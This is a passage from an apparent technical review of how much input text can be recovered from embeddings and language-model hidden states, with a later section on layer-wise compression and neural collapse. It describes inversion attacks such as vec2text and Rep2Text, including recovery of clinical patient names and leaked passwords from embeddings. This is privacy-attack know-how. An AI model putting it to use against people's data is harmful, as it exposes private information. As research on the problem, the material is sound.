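| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

The highest figure, 47.4 per cent, is for health-related instructions, not patient records. Elaasar and Lopes took these and the general instructions from the same collection of user prompts, selecting the health-related ones by keywords such as "symptom" and "treatment". They suggest that stock phrases, such as questions about a disease's symptoms, may have made these prompts easier to recover. If so, part of the difference between 24.5 and 47.4 per cent reflects how predictable the prompts are rather than how much detail the embeddings contain. The results for paraphrases also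 suggest that predictability matters. Exact recovery was lower for all three models when the general instructions were rephrased in less usual wording with the same meaning.

Code had the lowest rate of exact recovery and the lowest BERTScore for all three models. Its scores were between 47 and 68 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 87 to 98 for prose. The inverters had trained on web passages, so they may have been bad at writing code. The embeddings may also contain less of the code than they do of prose, since small changes in punctuation matter more in code. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

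In every category, exact recovery rose with the size of the embedding, which is 768 numbers in GTR-base, 1,024 in mistral-embed and 1,536 in text-embedding-3-small. But the three models differ in many other ways, and Elaasar and Lopes trained each inverter only once. They also used at most five rounds of correction, with a single candidate per round. This limited search is probably one reason they recovered only 9.0 per cent of Wikipedia passages from GTR-base, while Morris and colleagues reached 92 per cent with the same model. A more thorough attack would presumably recover more from the commercial models too.

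### From the last-token state to text

An embedding model learns to represent whole texts, whereas a language model has to keep in its last-token state only what helps with the next token and those after it. Zhao and colleagues tested how much text one can recover from that state with Rep2Text, which writes a reconstruction in a single pass. A small network, the adapter, turns the state h into several vectors that a second language model, the decoder, can take in as if they were tokens. For a 16-token text there are 16 of them:

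xᵢ = LN(Wₛh + gᵢx̃ᵢ)

The term Wₛh is the state, converted to the decoder's vector size where necessary. A two-layer network computes a separate term x̃ᵢ to add for each of the 16 vectors, gᵢ is a learned weight, and LN rescales the result. The decoder takes these vectors and an instruction as input and generates the text. Training used 640,000 Wikipedia sequences and updated only the adapter. Training the decoder as well raised ROUGE-1 by only 0.03.

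With Llama 3.1 8B as the decoder, the method recovered roughly half the words in 1,000 new 16-token sequences. ROUGE-1 at each model's best layer was 0.46 for states from Llama 3.2 3B, 0.48 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.55 for Mistral 7B and 0.64 for Gemma 7B. Topic scores were between 0.86 and 0.92. Gemma had the best word recovery but the lowest scores for topic and entities, so the ranking of models by how much they reveal depends on the metric. A larger decoder didn't help on states from Mistral, where Qwen 2.5 72B did slightly worse than Llama 3.2 3B on most measures.

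Longer texts lost their wording much faster than their topic:

| Tokens | Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Entities | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 16 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 32 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 64 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 128 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 256 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

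The smaller model scored only slightly below the larger one at 16 tokens, so the change of model explains little of the decline. The decoder still recovers more words from longer texts, about 5 of 8 (0.62) compared with about 23 of 64 (0.36). But two long English texts share many common words by chance, which may also be why ROUGE-1 stays at 0.30 from 128 to 256 tokens while the entity and topic scores keep falling.

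The best layer differed between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-1 was 0.46 at layer 5, peaked at 0.48 at layers 10 and 15, and fell to 0.40 at layer 30. Sentence structure also declined in the late layers, while the topic score stayed between 0.88 and 0.91 throughout. In Gemma 7B, ROUGE-1 instead rose from 0.45 at layer 4 to a maximum of 0.64 at layer 26 of 28. An early rise is expected because the last-token state has to gather information from the earlier tokens through attention. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) also compared two layers of a Llama 3 model and found that results at layer 15 were similar to or better than those at layer 7, depending on the test.

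Zhao and colleagues also trained vec2text on last-token states. On 32-token Wikipedia texts, its first guesses were nearly as good as Rep2Text's output (for Mistral, a ROUGE-1 of 0.38 against 0.41), but 50 rounds of correction did not improve them. Correction works for embeddings because texts with more similar embeddings usually have more similar wording, so comparing embeddings shows whether a guess is getting closer. Zhao and colleagues suspect that last-token states give a weaker signal. Two texts that differ in one word may have quite different states if that word changes what comes next. A state can therefore distinguish the texts and still be of little use in a step-by-step search.

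### What the decoder adds from its own knowledge

A decoder that has learned to write English can produce a convincing sentence from a vector that contains very little information. Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ctELM*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write abstracts of clinical trials from the abstracts' embeddings. To generate hypothetical trials, they then gave it vectors that didn't come from any abstract, such as points between two real embeddings, and it wrote plausible reports of trials that had never taken place. The fluency and detail of a recovered text are therefore not evidence that it is accurate.

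Rep2Text's reconstructions contain errors of this sort. One original passage was about the 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards in the foreign-language category, but the reconstruction was about 14 films and the 80th awards. The state evidently conveyed what kind of list this was. Wikipedia has many such lists with nearly the same opening, so the decoder could fill in the other words from what it had learned in training, but it had to guess the numbers.

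Shuffling the training pairs shows how well a decoder can score without the right vector. When Zhao and colleagues trained Rep2Text on Mistral states paired with unrelated texts, ROUGE-L fell from 0.474 to 0.076 and BERTScore from 0.782 to 0.396. This decoder can therefore get a BERTScore of about 0.4 by writing like Wikipedia, and scores above that level depend on the state. When they instead asked for the original words in reverse order, ROUGE-L was still 0.410, although learned patterns of normal word order are of little use in that task.

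Shuffling doesn't show how many of the recovered words come from the state. Once the decoder has inferred from the state that the text is about an actor, it can add "American", "born" and "voice actor", often correctly, without more information from the state. A stricter control would give a decoder only the topic of each text and measure how many words it gets right. Elaasar and Lopes ran neither this test nor one with shuffled embeddings, and they acknowledge that their results can't separate what the embedding contributes from what the decoder contributes.

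Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on clinical notes in which other researchers had replaced patients' names with invented ones. It recovered 89.2 per cent of full names, compared with 10.8 per cent for its first guess alone, though it reproduced only 26 per cent of the notes without error. Since nothing else in a note determines an invented name, this information must have come from the embedding. Some errors were close to the original, such as "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson".

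Testing on random strings would remove almost all the help an inverter gets from patterns in language, as it did in the tests of SIPIT. The closest equivalent for single vectors is an experiment by Seputis and colleagues with leaked passwords. Vec2text, which had not been trained on passwords, recovered 36 per cent of easy passwords such as "josue12", 22 per cent of medium ones and 4 per cent of hard ones from OpenAI embeddings. The hard passwords were also about three times as long as the easy ones, and some contained ordinary words, so the figures don't isolate the effect of randomness. Vec2text recovered no passwords from GTR-base embeddings, perhaps because the inverter for those embeddings had been trained only on Wikipedia passages.

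Text from another domain tests whether a decoder relies on patterns specific to its training data. On one-sentence clinical summaries, Rep2Text had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.37 for Mistral, slightly below its 0.41 on Wikipedia texts of the same length, while the score for vec2text's first guesses fell from 0.38 to 0.14. But Rep2Text's topic score dropped from 0.86 to 0.64, and its entity score from 0.66 to 0.48. Even this entity score may be too high, because the scoring instructions for clinical text count an age within five years of the true one as a good match. Zhao and colleagues conclude that exact recovery of clinical facts remains imperfect.

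The decoder's own knowledge is a much smaller concern for exact recovery than for partial recovery. Nobody could guess a little-known painter's birth date and birthplace from the style of Wikipedia, and vec2text checks every guess against the embedding. A ROUGE-1 score of 0.48 is harder to interpret, because we don't know how much of it comes from the state and how much from the decoder.

### Which other texts would give a similar vector

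A wrong reconstruction can still be informative if it produces nearly the same activation as the original text. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (*InversionView*, 2024) argue that the information in an activation is the set of inputs that produce similar activations. If the activations for "Mary is a doctor" and "Alice is a doctor" are both close to the one for "John is a doctor", while the activation for "John hates apples" is far from it, then the activation for "John is a doctor" represents the profession much more strongly than the name.

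Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, extended this approach to models with up to seven billion parameters. They assign each input x a probability that depends on the distance d between its activation z(x) and the target activation ẑ:

P(x; ẑ) ∝ k(d(z(x), ẑ)/ε)

The function k decreases with distance, and ε sets how close counts as similar. A generator based on GPT-2 learns to produce inputs with these probabilities. Luo and colleagues add noise to the activations during training, because otherwise the generator tends to memorise the one input paired with each activation. They then measure the feature consistency rate, which is the fraction of generated inputs that share a given feature with the original. If nine out of ten sentences generated for "John is a doctor" are about a doctor and one is about John, the rate is 0.9 for the profession and 0.1 for the name.

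In GPT-2 Small, they applied this to sentences of the form "When Ann and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Ann". They examined the outputs of all 144 attention heads at the last position. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 preserved the giver's name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 preserved the recipient's. Earlier research had identified the same heads by other methods, which is good evidence that the consistency rate detects something the model uses. About 3.5 per cent of the generated inputs lay outside the chosen distance, compared with 10.2 per cent for InversionView.

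The generator chooses only among sentences built from a template. If a template allows only two professions, random guessing would give a consistency rate of about 0.5. Luo and colleagues also report that the method works reliably only for inputs that are tens of tokens long.

What counts as lost also depends on ε. Since the model is almost certainly injective, only the original prompt remains as ε approaches zero. As ε grows, more details count as lost. Luo and colleagues justify a larger ε by arguing that neural networks are continuous, so later layers respond in nearly the same way to activations that are close enough together. But a continuous function can still amplify small differences. A low consistency rate for the name in "John is a doctor" would mean that the name has a small effect on the activation, but a sensitive decoder might still read it.

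Instead of sampling from all nearby texts, one can train a model to write the closest text it can. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*. They used reinforcement learning to train a copy of Qwen3.6 27B to write texts whose activations in the original model matched a given vector. After subtracting the average activation, the cosine similarity to the target was 0.80 for a single attempt and 0.87 for the best of 64, compared with 0.60 for the best match in ten million tokens of web text. Anyone with access to the original model can check such a score by running the text through it, without relying on a judge. A high score shows that the text produces a similar activation, but many different texts might do so equally well. The trained model gets no reward for finding all of them, and De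 Schamphelaere and colleagues note that its texts are less varied than examples taken from a corpus. A detail that all its texts share may therefore come from the activation or from the trained model's own tendencies.

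## What is compressed from layer to layer

Rep2Text recovered fewer words from the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B than from the middle ones, but it recovered the topic almost equally well from both. This is roughly what one would expect if, as a well-known theory holds, the layers of a trained network gradually discard whatever the output doesn't require. But the evidence for that theory depends heavily on how researchers measure compression.

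### The information bottleneck dispute

The theory starts from a trade-off called the information bottleneck. If X is the input, Y the correct label and T the activations of a layer, the best T is the one that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where β sets how many bits about the input one bit about the label is worth. An ideal layer would therefore contain what one needs to predict the label and as little else as possible.

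Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured how much information each layer of a small network carried about the input and the label as the network learned to sort 4,096 possible inputs into two classes. Its layers had between 2 and 12 neurons, each applying tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. To calculate the mutual information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated all values in a bin as the same. The layers gained information about the label in a short first phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss to the randomness of training on small batches of examples, and believed that it largely explains why deep networks don't overfit.

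However, the true mutual information in such a network cannot fall. The 4,096 equally likely inputs have an entropy of 12 bits. Tanh never gives two different numbers the same output, so for almost all weights every input has its own activation, and every layer carries all 12 bits throughout training. With continuous inputs, infinitely many inputs can each have their own activation, so the mutual information is infinite unless one adds noise or sorts the activations into bins. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) repeated the calculation with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves flattened out at 12 bits.

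They used a single neuron to explain what the bins had picked up. It receives −3, −1, 1 or 3 and has to separate 3 from the rest. Its output is approximately tanh(w(x − 2.3)), plus random noise of about 0.01, and the weight w grows during training. For a few illustrative weights, the outputs before noise are:

| Weight w | x = −3 | x = −1 | x = 1 | x = 3 | Information about x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
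| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.2 | −0.786 | −0.578 | −0.254 | 0.139 | 2 bits |
| 1 | −1.000 | −0.997 | −0.862 | 0.604 | about 1.5 bits |
| 5 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.998 | about 0.8 bits |

The information first rises as the outputs spread out, then falls as the three inputs with the same label merge. The remaining 0.8 bits are the entropy of the label. Without noise, the neuron would carry 2 bits at every weight except zero, because the outputs in the last row still differ in later decimal places.

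Goldfeld and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2017 network after building noise into it. Information about the input fell when inputs of the same class clustered together. When they constrained the weights so that few neurons reached the flat ends of tanh, the compression almost disappeared, and test accuracy was 98 per cent rather than 97. They conclude that the original plots had tracked clustering. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a review, notes that the bins and noise in the early studies were part of the measurement, not the network.

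*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019; first appeared in 2018) disputed the rest of the theory. In networks that used ReLU instead of tanh, information about the input rose throughout training. Training on all examples at once produced about as much compression as training on random batches, so the randomness wasn't the main cause of compression. Some networks also generalised well without compressing. But one of the paper's experiments supports the basic idea of the bottleneck. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about that part, even though their total information about the input increased. They lost it while the network was learning the relevant part, not in a separate phase afterwards.

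A network can cluster its inputs and still keep them distinct. Goldfeld and colleagues also trained a network on handwritten digits, and in its later layers images of the same digit moved closer together. Yet even with each neuron's activation sorted into one of only two bins, nearly every one of 10,000 images had its own pattern of activations in every layer.

The dispute now extends to language models. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that a seven-billion-parameter model went through both phases in pretraining, first gaining information about its outputs and then losing information about its inputs. The objection to the early plots applies here too. If the model's computation is deterministic and its states are almost always distinct, the exact amount of information about the inputs can't fall, so any measured fall must depend on which states the estimate treats as alike. *What do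 your logits know?* (2026) emphasises that a model isn't guaranteed to converge to an optimal bottleneck, and that even its outputs may contain information irrelevant to the prediction.

### How much of its own input a layer passes on

Mutual information is hard to estimate in large networks. Spiridonov and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring how well a decoder can reconstruct what a layer has just read. They studied nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All nine are convolutional networks, in which each layer moves a set of filters across its input and computes one number per filter at each location. A filter that covers 3 × 3 locations in 128 channels reads a patch of 1,152 numbers. If the layer has 128 filters, it turns this patch into 128 numbers, from which a linear decoder tries to reconstruct the original 1,152. The score is

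R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches)

so that 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average patch.

Counting only layers whose filters cover more than one location, the first layer had an R² of nearly 1 in seven of the nine networks, while the last layer scored 0.1 to 0.4. The exceptions were MobileNetV2, where R² fell only to 0.66, and EfficientNet-B0, where it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 in the last layer.

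Depth turned out to be a less consistent predictor than what Spiridonov and colleagues call effective compression. This is the number of directions needed to account for 98 per cent of the variance in a layer's patches, divided by the number of filters. Four neighbouring layers of ResNet50 show the difference. All four reduce 1,152 numbers to 128, but their patches vary in different numbers of directions:

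| Layer | Effective compression | R² |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 0.38 |

In the second layer, about 450 directions account for nearly all the variance, compared with about 880 in the first, so the 128 filters lose less. Across networks, the rank correlation between effective compression and R² ranged from −0.55 to −0.91. Depth predicted R² well in networks that repeat one type of layer, but not in ResNet50 or MobileNetV2, which alternate between widening and narrowing layers.

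These scores measure the loss at each layer, not the loss accumulated since the original image. A layer with an R² near 1 passes on almost everything it receives, but it may receive very little. For example, the last layer of VGG16 scored 0.98 after training on a task with 10 classes and 0.75 after training on one with 100. Random filters applied to the same patches showed the same average difference between the two tasks across the network, so the difference comes from the patches. Presumably the patches that reach the deep layers of the 10-class network vary so little that those layers have little information to lose.

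Multiplying the scores of successive layers does not give the total loss either. A 3 × 3 filter that moves one step at a time reads most locations nine times, so a detail missing from the output at one location may be present in the output next to it. ResNet50 also has connections that add a block's input to its output, so details can bypass the filters. A decoder with access to the whole layer might therefore recover much more than one would expect from these patch scores.

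The comparison with random weights suggests that much of the loss comes from the architecture. Trained layers were on average harder to invert than random ones in 10 of 13 networks, but the differences were mostly small. The average change in R² ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a version of ResNet18, and was −0.003 in ResNet50. Spiridonov and colleagues also copied features of the trained weights into random filters, one feature at a time. Making the filters respond as rarely as the trained ones lowered R² in all 13 networks, while copying the directions to which the trained filters respond raised it in 11. Training therefore has opposing effects on recoverability, and a net change near zero can be the sum of two larger changes.

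A low R² also doesn't prove that the rest of the patch is gone. Wider, nonlinear decoders recovered more from layers with a real bottleneck, so the linear scores are lower bounds, and how much information is usable depends on the decoder. R² gives most weight to the directions in which patches vary most, so a detail that accounts for little of the variance, such as a faint mark in an image, can survive or vanish with hardly any effect on the score. In a simplified model where R² and mutual information can both be calculated exactly, the trained filters of three layers carried less mutual information than random ones at every noise level. But in two of these layers, patches were easier to reconstruct from the trained filters when noise was low.

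### The entropy valley in transformers

In most transformers every layer has vectors of the same size, so there are no narrow layers to force compression. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, looked for it in how widely the vectors of a prompt spread out. They arranged the vectors at one layer as the rows of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, give the strength of the vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. Each direction's share of the total, and the entropy of these shares, are

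pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²  and  H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy is high when the vectors spread evenly over many directions and low when one direction dominates. Raising e to the power of the entropy, H, gives the effective rank, which is the number of equally strong directions that would produce the same entropy.

In Pythia 410M, an open language model, the entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and then rose again. The dip deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger Pythia models. In BERT, where every position has access to the whole text, entropy stayed high throughout. Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as an information bottleneck that filters out details the model doesn't need. In support, they report that vectors from some intermediate layer outperformed those from the last layer in nearly all of 32 embedding tasks, such as classification and clustering. *Variable-Width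 Transformers* (2026) also treats near-zero entropy as a collapse into very few dimensions, and reports that a model with narrower middle layers avoids it.

However, a matrix can have a low effective rank even when many directions are intact. Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 100 and ten of 1. After squaring, the first direction has a share of 99.9 per cent and each of the others about 0.01 per cent. The entropy is 0.0102, so the effective rank is 1.01, even though the vectors extend in eleven directions. If the noise is around 0.01, the ten weaker directions are easy to read. Without the dominant direction, the effective rank would be 10. The result also depends on the definition, as some researchers do not square the singular values, which gives an effective rank of 1.7 for the original matrix.

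Real models resemble this example. According to Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, the dip appears when the vector at the first position, which usually belongs to a marker for the start of the text, grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Let M be the squared length of this vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. They prove that

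σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. The proof is short. The square of the largest singular value is the most that the vectors can add up to along any single direction, when one squares their components and sums them. The direction of the first vector alone already gives M + αR. If M is 1,000 times R, the dominant direction has a share of at least 99.9 per cent, whatever the other vectors contain.

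To test whether the long vector causes the dip, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the MLP output that produces it in the first layer of Llama 3 8B. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia 410M, where the vector grows in several stages, they had to intervene at each stage to remove the dip. Gemma 7B develops the same imbalance in a different way, because its first vector is long from the start and the others get shorter. The theorem covers only one extreme vector per prompt, but a few of them would also lower the entropy.

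This explanation greatly weakens the case for information loss. Attention is causal, so the first position cannot access the rest of the prompt. If it holds a fixed start marker, its vector is the same for every prompt and contains no information about any of them. A drop in entropy caused by this vector is therefore not evidence that the other vectors have lost detail. The vector's length doesn't make it dominate later computation either, because transformers of this kind rescale each position's vector separately before attention or an MLP uses it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still describe the middle layers as discarding redundant information, but neither the theorem nor the intervention tests this.

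The long vector may even help to preserve detail. In the layers where it appears, many attention heads put most of their weight on the first position. That position adds almost nothing to the weighted average, so these heads leave the other vectors nearly unchanged. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* found that almost 80 per cent of attention in Llama 405B went to the start marker in a typical prompt. It also found that changing one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", affected other positions much more when the marker was removed. The marker slows the mixing between positions and so helps to keep their vectors distinct. The layers with the lowest entropy may therefore be among those where the details of separate words blend least.

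### Surface wording in the middle layers

If the middle layers replaced wording with meaning, two sentences with the same meaning should have similar vectors there, even when they share few words. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* with groups of three sentences. In a group like theirs, the first might be "Ines flew to Paris on Tuesday", the second "On Tuesday Ines took a plane to the French capital", and the third "Ines flew to Rome on Tuesday". A layer passes if the vectors of the first two are closer to each other than either is to the third.

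Errors caused by shared words occurred throughout Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, most often in the middle layers. Two models trained to produce embeddings were almost perfect when the misleading sentence differed only in a name, but did much worse when it changed an attribute, such as colour, or the relation between two things.

The test method may cause part of this effect. One version of the test averages the vectors of all tokens in a sentence, and sentences that share most of their words tend to have similar averages. But using only the last token's vector generally gave worse results on the sentences with changed names, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

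Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the token at each position. Accuracy was high in the first layers and lowest around the middle, then partly recovered before falling again near the output. Wording therefore affected distances most in roughly the same layers where the probes were least accurate. The researchers suggest that the middle layers temporarily encode the wording in another form.

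The partial recovery supports this suggestion. In a causal model, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, and the earlier positions have no access to its token. If the vector at the token's own position had lost the token in the middle layers, later layers could at best guess it from the preceding text. The middle-layer vector must therefore still have contained at least some of the information that the linear probe missed.

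Wording also affects what happens when researchers change a model's weights. Rizwan and colleagues edited individual facts in a model and then asked it about unrelated facts. The edit changed the model's most likely answer in 56.6 per cent of cases when the question was worded like the edited statement, and in 49.3 per cent when it was not. This modest difference shows that similar wording influences the model's behaviour as well as the distances between its vectors.

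The evidence conflicts on which layers produce the most useful vectors. Rizwan and colleagues found that performance on several kinds of embedding task stagnated or fell at 40 to 60 per cent of a model's depth, near the lowest entropy, and that the best layers came later. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran the 32 tasks from Skean and colleagues' study on larger models and found the best results between 25 and 75 per cent of depth. The studies used different models, which may account for some of the disagreement. Rizwan and colleagues also saw performance dip at mid-depth in an embedding model without causal attention, even though its entropy stayed roughly constant, so entropy alone can't explain where vectors become less useful.

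"Compressed" may mean that similar inputs have moved closer together, that a simple decoder recovers less, or that a few directions account for most of the variance. A name or number from the prompt may survive any of these changes. The first comes closest to real loss, because two inputs become indistinguishable once rounding gives them the same activation. To show that a layer has lost a name, one would have to compare prompts that differ only in that name and find that their activations differ by no more than the noise. Neither Nikolaou and colleagues nor von Strauss ran this exact test, but the smallest distances they measured between prompts did not shrink with depth.

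## Neural collapse, and why language models stop short of it

Image classifiers move the activations of similar inputs much closer together than language models do. If training continues after an image classifier already labels every training image correctly, its last-layer activations for images of the same class shrink towards a single point. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each possible next token, but its last-token states don't shrink to one point per token. If they did, they would lose the rest of the prompt. It is less clear how much of the remaining variation is useful information.

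### Complete collapse

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three types on seven image datasets and tracked the last-layer activations, or features, of the training images. Late in training, four things happen together. First, the features of each class converge to their mean. Second, the class means, measured from the average over all classes, become equally long and point as far apart as possible, so that with C classes the cosine between any two is −1/(C−1). With three classes the means end up 120 degrees apart, and with ten about 96 degrees. Third, the weights that the last layer uses to score a class align with that class's mean. Fourth, as a result, the network chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the feature.

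The measure for the first property uses two covariance matrices. If h is a feature, m the mean of its class and g the average over all classes, they are

S = average of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ  and  B = average of (m − g)(m − g)ᵀ

S describes the spread within classes and B the spread between them. The within-class variability is

tr(S B⁺) / C

where tr adds up the diagonal entries and B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of B, the matrix counterpart of dividing by B. Suppose each feature were a single number, with two class means at 1 and −1 and features that typically lie 0.1 from their class mean. Then S would be 0.01, B would be 1, and the variability would be 0.005. In the experiments it kept falling long after the network had stopped making errors on the training images.

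Variation within classes can remain even when the value is low, because the pseudoinverse leaves out directions in which the class means don't differ. Ten class means differ in at most nine directions, while a feature in ResNet18, one of the networks tested, has 512 numbers. The measure therefore misses variation in at least 503 directions, which must also vanish under the definition of collapse.

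If ten classes collapsed completely, the feature could take only ten values. It would contain at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information about the image, however many numbers it had. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, is 24,576 bits uncompressed. All photographs of ships would have the same feature, so even a decoder with unlimited computing power could at best return a typical ship.

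### Reading what remains

Real networks only approach this state, and the small differences that remain can be informative. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs of unrelated classes, such as cat and ship, and trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels alone. By the usual measure, the features collapsed into five clusters. A clustering algorithm given only the number of classes to look for still found two groups within each cluster, and these largely matched the original classes. A linear classifier trained on the reconstructed labels identified the original class of new images with over 93 per cent accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The groups were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

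Five fully collapsed clusters could reveal at most log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits. Naming one of ten equally common classes correctly 93 per cent of the time takes at least 2.7 bits, by Fano's inequality. The features therefore contained information about the images that the training labels did not. This information was about categories, not about details of a particular photograph, and it did not survive in every case. Yang and colleagues found no such structure in VGG, an older type of network. When they merged classes that look alike, the features of crabs and lobsters mixed, as did those of bicycles and motorcycles.

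New images may also collapse less than training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that collapse in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to the test set, but Yang and colleagues report that other researchers did see it carry over, even to new classes. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that the spread in the training set differs from the spread in the whole population by at most order 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples per class. With few examples the two can differ considerably, so collapse among training images may overstate how much a classifier discards from new images.

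An observer might hope to avoid the collapse by reading an earlier layer. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) measured collapse at each layer in three types of network, using five image datasets. In most cases, variability within classes fell steadily through the early layers and then levelled off, while the class means kept moving apart through to the last layer. For handwritten digits and house numbers, choosing the nearest class mean in a fairly early layer gave the same answers as the whole network. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, this was true only of the last layers, and training did not noticeably reduce variability within classes. An observer would therefore have to read an earlier layer when the task is easy than when it is hard. These results, too, are for training images only.

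### Why next-token prediction is different

The transformer architecture does not prevent collapse. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that in deep networks trained with a penalty on large weights, the best possible weights produce nearly collapsed features, and that these features get closer to full collapse as depth increases.

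The proof relies on each layer adding to its input, which lets the network move its features into the collapsed arrangement in many small steps. Taking more, smaller steps lowers the total penalty because the penalty grows with the square of the weights. Ten layers can multiply a number by roughly 2.7 if each adds a tenth of the current value, for a total penalty of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. With a hundred layers, each can add a hundredth instead, and the total penalty falls to 100 × 0.01² = 0.01.

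The theorem assumes that identical contexts always have the same label. This assumption is realistic for a transformer that classifies reviews or detects spam, and experiments on film reviews showed the predicted collapse. In language pretraining, the same context can have many continuations, so Súkeník and colleagues do not expect collapse there.

In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) identify this ambiguity as one of four ways language modelling departs from the usual conditions for collapse. Over half the stories in their training data begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows the phrase in only three quarters of them. Second, there are too many classes. A space with d dimensions has room for at most d + 1 equally separated class means, but the data contained 29,233 different tokens, each its own class, and the widest model had 1,024 dimensions. Third, some tokens are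 far more common than others. Finally, language models are usually trained on the same text only a few times, so training ends long before the point at which classifiers collapse.

Ambiguity forces states apart because the model has to express probabilities. It gives each possible next token z a score, w_z · h, where h is the last-token state and w_z the output weights for that token. The scores of any two tokens z and z′ satisfy

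(w_z − w_z′) · h = ln(p_z / p_z′)

where p_z and p_z′ are their probabilities. Suppose that Paris is three times as likely as Rome after one context, and that the two are equally likely after another. The left-hand side must then be 1.10 for the first context and 0 for the second. The two states have to differ, even if the next word turns out to be Paris both times.

A weaker form of collapse is still possible. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* that, in a simplified model, the states of two contexts converge in direction if the contexts allow the same set of next tokens, while a perpendicular component preserves their different probabilities. They saw the same pattern in a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 104 tokens. Under this theory, two contexts that lead to exactly the same predictions need not have different states. For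 example, the state could lose the day on which Ines flew if that day makes no difference to what comes next.

Ambiguity also becomes rarer as contexts get longer, because few long contexts occur twice in the training data and so most have only one recorded continuation. This again favours collapse. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied this case with 800 artificial sequences, each with a colour, a shape and an arbitrary number, and eight labels such as "red circle". Early in training, sequences that shared a colour or a shape had similar states, although the labels did not indicate the similarity. By the end of 10,000 passes through the data, the larger models had lost much of this structure, and their states depended mainly on the label. The similarities could remain visible in earlier layers. Real language models make only a few passes through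 their data, so their training may stop well before this stage.

### Measuring collapse in language models

Wu and Papyan trained 230 models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters on simple children's stories and measured how close they came to collapse. With larger models and more training, variability within classes fell, and the class with the nearest mean more often matched the model's prediction. But the output weights did not align with the class means, and no model collapsed fully. Among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, lower variability correlated weakly with better predictions (R² = 0.19).

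The fall in variability is hard to interpret because Wu and Papyan's measure depends on the length of the vectors. The standard measure divides the variance within two classes by the squared distance between their means. If every vector becomes ten times longer, both quantities grow a hundredfold and the ratio stays the same. Wu and Papyan divided by the squared distance a second time to give more weight to classes that are hard to separate. The same change in length then makes their score a hundred times smaller, although the classes overlap as much as before. They also report that class means got longer with model width and training, so some of the apparent collapse may be due to length alone.

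*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) describes the same mistake in an earlier version of the paper, which reported a 145-fold improvement between small and large models. A factor of 64 in that figure reflected only the number of dimensions, and the improvement disappeared when the standard ratio was used.

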